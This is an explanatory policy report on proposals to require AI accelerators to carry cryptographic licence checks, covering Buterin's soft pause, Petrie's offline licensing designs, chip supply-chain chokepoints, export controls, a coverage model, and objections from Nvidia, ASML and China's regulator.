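# Mandating licence-enforcing AI chips through chip fabrication and export controls

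## What a licence-enforcing chip is and who makes AI chips

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A licence-enforcing chip is an accelerator that stops or slows down unless it holds a valid, unexpired cryptographic authorisation. If the issuer stops issuing authorisations, the chip stops or slows down when its current one expires, so nobody has to seize it or cut its power. Some supporters want a way to slow or stop AI development worldwide, while others want US export controls to keep working after chips are smuggled abroad.

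Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a brake on AI computing in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). "d/acc" stands for defensive acceleration, his programme of speeding up technologies that protect people. Industrial-scale AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of the bodies could halt the hardware by withholding its signature. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its usable AI compute (the processing power available for AI work) by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment, which he calls a soft pause. He does not aim for 100 per cent because that would mean kill switches in consumer laptops and harsh measures against small countries.

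Buterin would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would turn to the hardware only if convinced that liability rules were too weak. His doubts about ordinary regulation also explain the design. He argues that regulation tends to fit the technology of its day. California's SB-1047 bill, for example, targeted models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also exempt their own armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. He therefore wants the weekly signatures to be identical for every device, so that a body signing for one chip signs for all of them and nobody can quietly keep a military cluster running. The chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that they could not be issued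 in secret.

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, Buterin answered that engineers and policymakers should build the pause button now and leave AI development at its present speed. In the 2025 essay he called the button a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

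### How the chip checks its authorisation

The chip relies on ordinary cryptography. The issuing body signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not forge one. The chip needs to hold only the public key, which can be widely known but must be impossible to change, because an owner who replaced it with his own could sign his own authorisations. The most secure place for it is a set of fuses that the manufacturer permanently burns into the silicon. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that existing chips might be able to run, with the regulator's key in the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. The manufacturer signs the firmware, and the chip will not start if that signature is missing.

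When a chip of Petrie's design starts up, it searches its protected memory for a licence. The licence is a small file that contains the number of one device, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks that the device number matches its own, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, that the allowance is sensible and that the signature is valid. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number so that the owner cannot reuse the licence, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no more computing until its owner supplies one.

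This is offline licensing, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers had proposed in January 2024, as had a RAND Corporation team led by Gabriel Kulp. Petrie credits both groups. "Offline" means that the chip needs no standing connection to the regulator, so disconnecting it does not remove the need for a licence. An owner whose data centre has no internet link can read off the device numbers, email them to the regulator from elsewhere and carry the licences back in by hand.

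Petrie's licence is a compute budget, whereas Buterin's weekly signature is a time limit. A time limit expires everywhere at once, whether or not the chips have done any work. But the chip has to track time, and an owner with physical possession may be able to tamper with its clock. A compute budget needs only a counter. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a fairly typical speed for an accelerator, would use up in 6.8 days of continuous use. Either scheme could therefore require renewal about once a week. However, owners could delay a pause by saving up compute budgets. Somebody with ten unused licences of that size could run for about ten more weeks after the regulator stopped signing. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only in return for attestation, a signed statement from the chip,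 showing that it has used up the old ones.

If a chip's owner can rewrite the memory that records used licences, the owner can use one licence again and again. Petrie prefers to keep the record in spare fuses, which nobody can restore once the chip has burnt them, but he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could accept a new licence only about every two and a half weeks. Weekly renewal would take 260 fuses. A shortage of fuses therefore gives the regulator a reason to issue larger licences, but a pause would then take effect more slowly. Alternatively, the chip can generate a request containing a new random number, which the regulator signs and returns. An old reply won't work because the number has changed. This removes the need for a record, but the owner must contact the regulator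 at every renewal and every restart.

Because each of Petrie's licences names a device, a regulator can refuse one owner while supplying the next. Export enforcement depends on this. A stolen chip soon stops working, and a smuggler has to lie to the regulator to keep his chips working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly recommends supplementing export controls and inspections with chips that disable themselves after tampering, an unauthorised move or the expiry of a licence, though it does not expect perfect security from them. Buterin would consider the power to choose among devices a defect, since a government that can choose will exempt its own. Petrie's mechanism could still enforce a pause, and he notes that regulators might withhold licences generally if an AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. But other countries would have no assurance that the regulator was withholding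 them from everyone. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence, an option Petrie raises as a precaution against the theft of a key, would help somewhat.

Petrie guessed in 2024 that engineers could write a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it by firmware update within a year. He estimated that a more secure version built into the hardware of new chips would take two to four years. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 accelerator already listed signed firmware and protection against reinstalling older firmware, which suggested to him that the chip had the essential parts. He also thought the job was probably simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining limiter that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because a licence check doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. But Nvidia soon accidentally released a driver that removed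 the limiter from one of its cards, and Petrie warns that attackers can keep exploiting a single flawed firmware release on any chip whose owner never updates past it. Physical attacks are even harder to rule out, and he only hopes that they would cost too much to repeat across thousands of chips. These are one author's estimates, made without access to the chips' internal designs.

### One accelerator from design to data centre

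Nvidia, in California, designs the circuits and writes the firmware for its recent Blackwell accelerators, so any licence check in them would begin with Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the largest designers and estimates that their chips make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Huawei is Chinese and the others are American. Google develops its TPU accelerators with Broadcom, another American company. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

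Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry for nearly all AI chips is TSMC in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung, in South Korea, had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, had 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC's revenue grew 20 per cent over the previous quarter, bringing it closer to Samsung. These shares cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars, so they understate how far AI depends on TSMC.

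TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. Lithography machines use light to project the patterns of an advanced chip onto a silicon wafer. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which print the finest patterns. It competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, along with Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the chip's layers.

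Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* singles out three inputs to an accelerator. The first is the processor wafer, which TSMC makes on its 3 to 5 nanometre nodes (generations of manufacturing technology, with later ones doing more computation for the same energy). The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. Only three companies sell HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (the figures add up to 101).

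The ranking of the three firms is less stable than their number. SK hynix had held 58 per cent a quarter earlier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026), a South Korean news report, cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on regional export statistics, so it is much less reliable than a company's accounts. It hardly matters for a mandate which of the two leads, since both are South Korean.

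The third input is advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one module. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. TSMC does not publish its capacity, but trade estimates collected by Epoch AI put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold increase.

The finished modules go to server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, which mount them on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. More companies work at this stage than at the earlier ones, which makes it a poor place to enforce rules. Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose count does not include every owner. A regulator issuing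 licences would therefore deal mostly with a few large companies, which Petrie says can handle the paperwork.

A chokepoint is a production step controlled by so few firms that rules for those firms also bind nearly everyone downstream. By these figures, EUV lithography, leading-edge manufacturing and HBM are all chokepoints, but none is wholly under American jurisdiction.

### Export controls and where a rule could apply

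An export control is a law that forbids people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without the government's permission. Whether an exporter needs permission depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the rules have covered advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The permission is called an export licence, and it is separate from the licence that a chip checks. BIS can grant an export licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as limits on who uses the goods and for what, a ban on resale, or a requirement to report where the goods are. In principle, BIS could also approve a sale only on the condition that the chips enforce licences.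 The Chip Security Act, a piece of US legislation, applies a similar idea to a more modest feature, location checks for exported chips. Petrie expects that chip companies might welcome a licence-enforcement condition if it opened markets that are otherwise closed to them.

A government that wanted licence enforcement in every accelerator could require chip designers to build it in. Designers control both the circuits and the firmware, so they are best able to comply. The United States could bind Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD under its own law, for chips sold at home as well as abroad. Such a rule would not cover Huawei or any new designer beyond the reach of US law.

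A rule on foundries would cover the newcomers, because TSMC could not lawfully make an accelerator without the feature, whoever designed it. But TSMC is a Taiwanese company, so the US would need either Taiwan's cooperation or the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Foundries also work from circuit patterns. If the licence check sits in firmware that the designer loads later, the foundry cannot tell from the patterns whether the check will work, and would have to rely on somebody else's certificate.

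A rule on exporters would require the least legal change, because BIS already has the power to set conditions on exports. But it would also cover the fewest chips, since it leaves out every chip that stays in the country. Buterin objects that export controls have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy, and he would prefer limits that apply to everyone equally.

His target gives a rough way to compare the three. If a fraction *u* of the world's working AI compute lacks the licence check, withholding every signature can cut the total by at most 1 − *u*. A 90 per cent cut requires *u* to be at most a tenth, and a 99 per cent cut at most a hundredth. A rule that applied only to exporters would almost certainly achieve neither, because so much of the world's AI compute is in American data centres.

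For the other two rules, *u* has two sources. One is the stock of chips already running when the mandate begins, which becomes a smaller share of the total as new chips arrive. If the world's total doubled every year, the original stock would make up an eighth of it after three years and a sixteenth after four. Firmware updates to old chips could speed this up. The other source is the outside share, the fraction of newly produced AI compute that comes from makers the mandate does not bind, which does not shrink simply because time passes. If the outside share stayed at 20 per cent, the deepest possible cut would settle at 80 per cent, however well the licensed chips worked.

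## The case for a mandate through a few companies

Supporters of a mandate argue that developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to build frontier AI (the most capable systems), that a few companies make those chips, and that governments can regulate those companies. They also argue that a licence check built into a chip keeps working after the chip is sold. If all four claims are true, rules for about a dozen firms would govern AI computing everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to them.

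The supporters want this for different purposes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), in which Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed offline licensing, is a report from the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security) and is mainly about export policy. Smugglers evade broad export controls, which also cost American chip companies sales and encourage other countries to do without American parts. If chips needed a licence to operate, the government could permit more sales and still cut off a buyer who broke the terms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want an international body that can stop any training run above a set size. Their paper is subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, and one of its eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Buterin wants to be able to cut the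 world's total compute.

### From scarce chips to a switch inside each one

The computing power behind the leading models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They also prefer to regulate compute because officials can count the operations in a training run, whereas tests of a model may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They concede that any fixed limit goes out of date as developers learn to train good models with less compute, so they would have an expert panel keep revising it. Buterin's pause avoids this difficulty because it cuts all industrial AI computing at once and needs no threshold.

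On the second step, CNAS pointed out that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only they would have to coordinate. It named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important. But a pause has to cover nearly all AI compute, not just the cutting-edge chips CNAS was describing, because slower chips can also do AI work in large enough numbers.

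Supporters propose both rewards and penalties to get the companies to comply. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments". The department would promise chip designers access to markets that controls might otherwise close, provided they built in a specified set of security features. This would require no public money, because the reward is revenue that export controls now deny to the companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require manufacturers to hold a permit for producing high-performance chips above a quota. They would deny violators lithography machines and chip-design software, and would use the same chokepoints as a threat against countries and companies that refuse to join.

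The companies already know how to build most of the parts. CNAS noted that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel sells Xeon server processors with features that the buyer can activate later, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing compute. These products show that a manufacturer can control a chip's functions after selling it. They are weaker evidence that a determined owner could not bypass the control. CNAS acknowledged that companies do not usually design commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

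*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) tries to close that gap. Petrie's earlier firmware design has a single check that an attacker might defeat, so the new one spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and the block tops it up through the random-number exchange Petrie described for firmware. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie calculates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

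This design would also make a rule on foundries easier to enforce. Unlike a firmware check, security blocks show up in the circuit patterns, where auditors could find them. Petrie suggests that they also take apart and photograph a sample of the finished chips. But he presents a design and no working chip, and the design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. He treats a government openly unlocking its own chips as a harder case.

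Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent in international law. It has been joined by 191 states and also depends on control over a few hard-to-make inputs, though they admit that it failed to stop North Korea. One such holdout would matter less for a soft pause than it does with nuclear weapons, because a country that stayed outside with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would barely change the depth of the cut.

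### Why supporters want it installed before a crisis

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines using the pause when nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe. He thinks an extra year or two at that point could be worth a hundred years of work done in complacent times, because people would work as they do in a war. Until then, he argues, the ability to pause would do developers little harm. CNAS likewise wrote that governments need not use the features as soon as they are in place. On this view, an early mandate would make a later pause possible and do little harm in the meantime.

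Governments need to mandate the hardware before they need to use it, because nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has already left the factory. CNAS expected development and deployment to take months at best and more probably years. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, and they want work to begin at once. But they expect their preferred hardware, tamper-proof modules in which a supervising processor monitors everything the chip does, to need several years of research. If the forecast is right, only the firmware version could be ready in time.

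### How quickly coverage would grow

A simple model gives the speed at which a mandate would take hold. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute grows *g*-fold every year, that makers inside the regime put the check in every new chip from the first day, that outside makers supply a constant share *s* of new compute, and that nobody retires a chip. Call the stock on the first day 1. After *t* years it is *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, so the additions come to *g*<sup>*t*</sup> − 1, and a fraction 1 − *s* of them carry the check. Dividing by the whole stock gives the licensed share:

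(1 − *s*)(1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

If the stock triples every year and the outside share is 10 per cent, the licensed share is 80 per cent after two years. It then approaches 90 per cent but never reaches it, so Buterin's lower target, a 90 per cent cut, is impossible at that outside share. At an outside share of 5 per cent, the 90 per cent cut becomes possible after about 2.7 years.

Annual tripling now slightly overstates the growth of the stock of computing capacity. The stock did triple in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The compute that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The two recent rates are consistent, because a stock whose additions grow 2.5-fold a year eventually grows at that rate too. In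 January 2026 Epoch AI had estimated 3.3-fold annual growth, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, from a trend that went back to 2022 and so included the 2023 surge. With *g* at 2.6, the model gives the following results.

| Outside share | Licensed after 2 years | Licensed after 4 years | Deepest possible cut | Years until a 90% cut is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 98% | 100% | 2.4 |
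| 2% | 84% | 96% | 98% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 81% | 93% | 95% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 77% | 88% | 90% | never |
| 20% | 68% | 78% | 80% | never |

Rapid growth in AI compute worries many supporters of the mandate, but it also helps the mandate work, because new chips soon provide far more compute than the old ones. A slump in chip sales would delay this effect. At a growth rate of 2, the wait at an outside share of 5 per cent lengthens from 3.1 years to 4.2. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

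The outside share matters more than the growth rate. A change in growth moves the date of an effective pause by a year or so, but a rise in the outside share from 5 to 10 per cent makes the 90 per cent cut unattainable. Chinese production is the obvious part of the outside share. New designers beyond the reach of the rules would add to it, as would any consumer graphics cards used for AI, since Buterin exempts consumer hardware. The model also holds the outside share constant. If outside makers grew faster than the rest, the licensed share could rise for a few years and then fall.

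According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were operating. Even a successful 90 per cent cut would leave about 1.6 million running. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in training, about 2,900 of them could reach that ceiling in 100 days, so the remaining chips could support hundreds of such runs at once. Buterin's pause would slow AI development as a whole, but a ban on large training runs would also require monitoring the chips that stayed on.

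### Retirement and design time

The model does not account for owners retiring chips. Epoch AI thinks retirement has little effect on the total, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. It has little effect on the mandate for the same reason. If every chip ran for exactly five years, the 90 per cent cut at an outside share of 5 per cent would become possible about two months sooner. Retirement does not raise the ceiling, because outside makers replace their old chips with more unlicensed ones. It might also slow down when it would help most, because if a pause looked likely, chips without a licence check would become more valuable and owners would have a reason to keep them running.

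Design time makes a bigger difference. The 3.1 years in the table start when makers inside the regime begin shipping only licensed chips. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious technical work to make the hardware secure enough. Adding that time puts the 90 per cent cut between 4.6 and 7.1 years after the decision. If governments decided in December 2026, they could first carry out a pause of that depth between mid-2031 and early 2034.

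The stock of unlicensed chips also grows during the design period. At 2.6-fold a year, it would be about four times as large after 18 months and 46 times as large after four years, though growth may well slow before then. On the four-year estimate, 98 per cent of the unlicensed chips that the mandate had to deal with would have been made after governments decided on it. So the rules for chips sold during the design period matter much more than the rules for chips running today.

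This is a strong argument for doing the work in stages, as CNAS proposed. Firmware updates would come first, for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, would come next, followed by tamper-proof ones. Petrie still regards firmware as the fastest route. If designers made every chip they sold from now on able to accept a licence check by firmware update, chips sold during the design period would be weakly licensed instead of unlicensed.

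### Chips already installed

Buterin mentions registration and location checks for hardware as ways to carry out a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, in which each chip gets an identity when it leaves the factory and a register records its owner, transfers and declared use. Auditors would visit large data centres, sometimes without notice, to look for unregistered chips. To register chips already in service, a government would have to start with their owners. Most of a first register could come from the inventories of the five American companies with 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. But registration does not give an old chip an off-switch, so in a pause officials would have to order its owner to turn it off and then check that the owner had obeyed.

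A firmware update could add the switch to existing chips, within a year by Petrie's estimate. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this kind of offline licensing easy to introduce but rate its resistance to tampering as low. They also describe sealing existing chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a supervising processor, but the technology for this does not yet exist. Low resistance may be tolerable in the data centres of large, well-known companies. CNAS thought tamper-evidence could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time, and these companies have much to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. Inspectors could not check chips in a smuggler's warehouse, because they would not know where to go.

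The gain from a retrofit could be large. If it reached a fraction *r* of the old stock, the licensed share would rise by *r* × *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>. At an outside share of 5 per cent and growth of 2.6, the wait for a 90 per cent cut would fall from 3.1 years to 1.6 if all of those five companies' chips accepted the update. That is optimistic, because some older models may lack the necessary security hardware. If the retrofit reached only half of the old stock, the wait would be 2.3 years.

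For chips whose owners refuse the update or cannot install it, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that governments could cut off further firmware updates, and even electricity or internet access, to operators who break the rules, which would force many of their chips out of service. But a government can do this only on its own territory and only to data centres it knows about. Retrofitting the five companies' chips also cannot make up for a large share held by outside makers. If that share were 10 per cent, the 90 per cent cut would still be out of reach even with a retrofit, because outside makers would go on adding unlicensed chips every year.

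## The case that a mandate would backfire

Opponents argue that a mandate would increase the share of chips outside its reach, because buyers and governments would avoid chips that somebody else can switch off. They also argue that the switch itself would be dangerous, because an attacker might learn to use it. They have mostly made these arguments against narrower measures, such as limits on chipmaking tools and location checks for exported chips, and some apply to licence enforcement better than others.

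### Buyers could turn to other suppliers

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict ASML's sales of DUV machines to China. In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports his complaint that the bill covers eleven-year-old technology while China already imports considerable numbers of 3 and 4 nanometre chips. He thought it unrealistic to expect such restrictions to stop China's technological development, and warned that Chinese companies might copy Western technology illegally even sooner.

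ASML, Dassen's company, has a lot of money at stake. China's share of its equipment sales rose from 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 23 per cent in the third, according to *阿斯麦称美国反华法案“是个糟糕的主意”* (申, 2026). The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). John Moolenaar, who sponsors the bill and chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry anyway and eventually push ASML out of the market.

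Supporters of controls have interests too. American toolmakers already face the restrictions that the bill would extend to ASML, their Dutch competitor, so they would gain if ASML lost the same customers. Among supporters of licence-enforcing chips, PauseAI campaigns for the halt that the chips would make possible. Buterin, another supporter, co-founded a blockchain and suggests publishing the weekly signatures on one.

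Dassen was talking about a ban on selling machines, which leaves the buyer with nothing. A licence-enforcing chip works normally as long as its licences arrive, so a mandate would give the buyer less reason to look elsewhere. But a mandate would change the product for everyone, while a ban on sales to China affects only Chinese buyers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes government backdoors in encryption, warns that security mechanisms in US chips could lead other countries to buy from alternative suppliers, including Chinese ones. It was writing about the location checks in the Chip Security Act, and it cites worries about privacy, national control of data, and the performance lost to extra components and processing. The loss of performance from licensing looks small, because a chip that verifies one signature a week does almost no extra work, and even Petrie's security blocks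 would take up very little of its area. The worries about privacy and national control of data are harder to dismiss.

A small shift to unlicensed chips would be enough to spoil a soft pause. Suppose outside makers would supply 5 per cent of new AI compute if the mandate did not change what buyers chose. If buyers then moved about one-nineteenth of their purchases from licensed to unlicensed chips, the outside share would reach 10 per cent, the level at which a 90 per cent cut becomes impossible. But outside makers would have to double their output to fill those orders. If they already sell everything they can make, new customers will at first only push up their prices. Higher prices would help them pay for new factories, so the shift would probably come years after the mandate, if at all.

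The argument therefore depends on what rivals can make and how much they would have made anyway. Chinese companies already have strong reasons to replace foreign chips and tools, as Moolenaar says, so a mandate would be to blame only for the additional output. The argument applies to any government's mandate that leaves out a capable maker. It would be much weaker against a mandate that China also enforced on its own companies, because dissatisfied buyers would have few other suppliers. It would be stronger if governments enforced the mandate by withholding lithography machines, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, since Dassen was criticising that kind of measure.

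### An attacker could stop the chips

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia argued that building a kill switch into its processors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because they run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security so that no single failure can bring it down, but a mandatory switch would give every chip the same weak point. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly argues that attackers who exploited an offline licensing mechanism could make all US-made chips useless and shut down the systems that rely on them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years after newer ones no longer had it.

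Both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while keeping a way in for the government. Hardly anyone adopted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users forge the data field that gave the government access, so they could keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The flaw did not let strangers listen in, so Clipper is better evidence that owners will escape a control built into their chips than that outsiders will seize it.

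Nvidia directs much of its criticism at secret backdoors and at controls that work without the user's knowledge. Offline licensing need not be secret. The regulator can publish the whole design, so researchers could look for flaws before the chips are made. The chip holds only a public key and needs no network connection that an intruder could use. But Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and a driver who knows about the remote may still object to it. The company accepts only optional software that the customer controls, which would be useless for a pause because owners could turn it off.

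The damage an attacker could do depends on what he obtains. A thief who copied the signing key could issue licences, and so keep chips running when the regulator wanted them to stop. To stop chips, he would usually have to prevent the regulator from issuing licences, for example by destroying its key or crippling its computers. In at least one design, however, he could also do it with a forged licence. The chip in Petrie's firmware design rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than those it has used before, so a forgery with the highest possible number would make it reject every later licence, unless the designers limited how far the number could jump. The thief would still have to get the forgery into each chip. A bug in the code that reads licences might also let him disable chips, but again only those he could reach.

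Chip owners already depend on Nvidia to keep its firmware signing key secret, because anyone who stole it could write firmware that disables Nvidia's accelerators. But owners decide when to install new firmware, and their chips keep working without updates. The main risk a mandate adds is that a chip stops working if nobody renews its licence, and publishing the chip's design does not remove that risk.

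Longer licences would reduce the risk. If a chip's owner renews a one-week licence halfway through, the chip always has at least three and a half days left when the regulator's system fails. A four-week licence renewed in the same way leaves at least two weeks for repairs, but some chips would then run for four weeks after the regulator announced a pause. Letting owners save up unused licences would also keep chips running through both outages and pauses, so a hospital would want a reserve, but a regulator planning a pause would want to forbid it.

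Splitting the signing power among several holders protects against theft but can make a breakdown more likely. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of being unable to sign when needed, and that these failures are independent.

| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that signing stops | Who can impose a pause |
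|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% | That holder |
| All of three holders | 0.0001% | 3% | Any one holder |
| Any two of three holders | 0.03% | 0.03% | Any two holders |

Buterin's proposal requires all three bodies to sign, which protects best against forged licences and worst against accidental shutdown. Requiring any two of the three signatures protects against both risks much better than relying on one body, but then no single body can call a pause. The figures are only illustrative, and the true risks would be higher if all three bodies ran the same software.

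Many of the machines on Nvidia's list, such as hospital scanners, would probably fall outside a mandate for data-centre accelerators. But a hospital may rely on an AI service that runs in a data centre, and a pause would deliberately cut off many such services. A regulator that licenses each device separately could exempt the hospital's provider. Under Buterin's scheme, every device would need the same signatures, so neither hospitals nor armies could be exempted.

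The security argument would defeat a mandate altogether only if an attacker could stop large numbers of chips for longer than their owners and the regulator needed to restart them. Nobody has shown that this is possible against a well-designed offline scheme, but nobody has run such a scheme on millions of chips. The argument applies to every licence-enforcing chip, whether the United States or an international body signs the licences.

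Nvidia had a commercial reason to speak so firmly. Only days earlier, a Chinese regulator had questioned it about exactly this kind of switch.

### Other countries could refuse the chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US export restrictions. The United States had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. In it, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them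 down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote control. No US law required a remote shutdown switch at the time, so the regulator was reacting, at least officially, to proposals.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but by 12 August the authorities had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands of these chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

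China kept its restrictions when the United States offered a more powerful chip, the H200. Washington eased its export policy for the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The first deliveries reached China in August under case-by-case import permits, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

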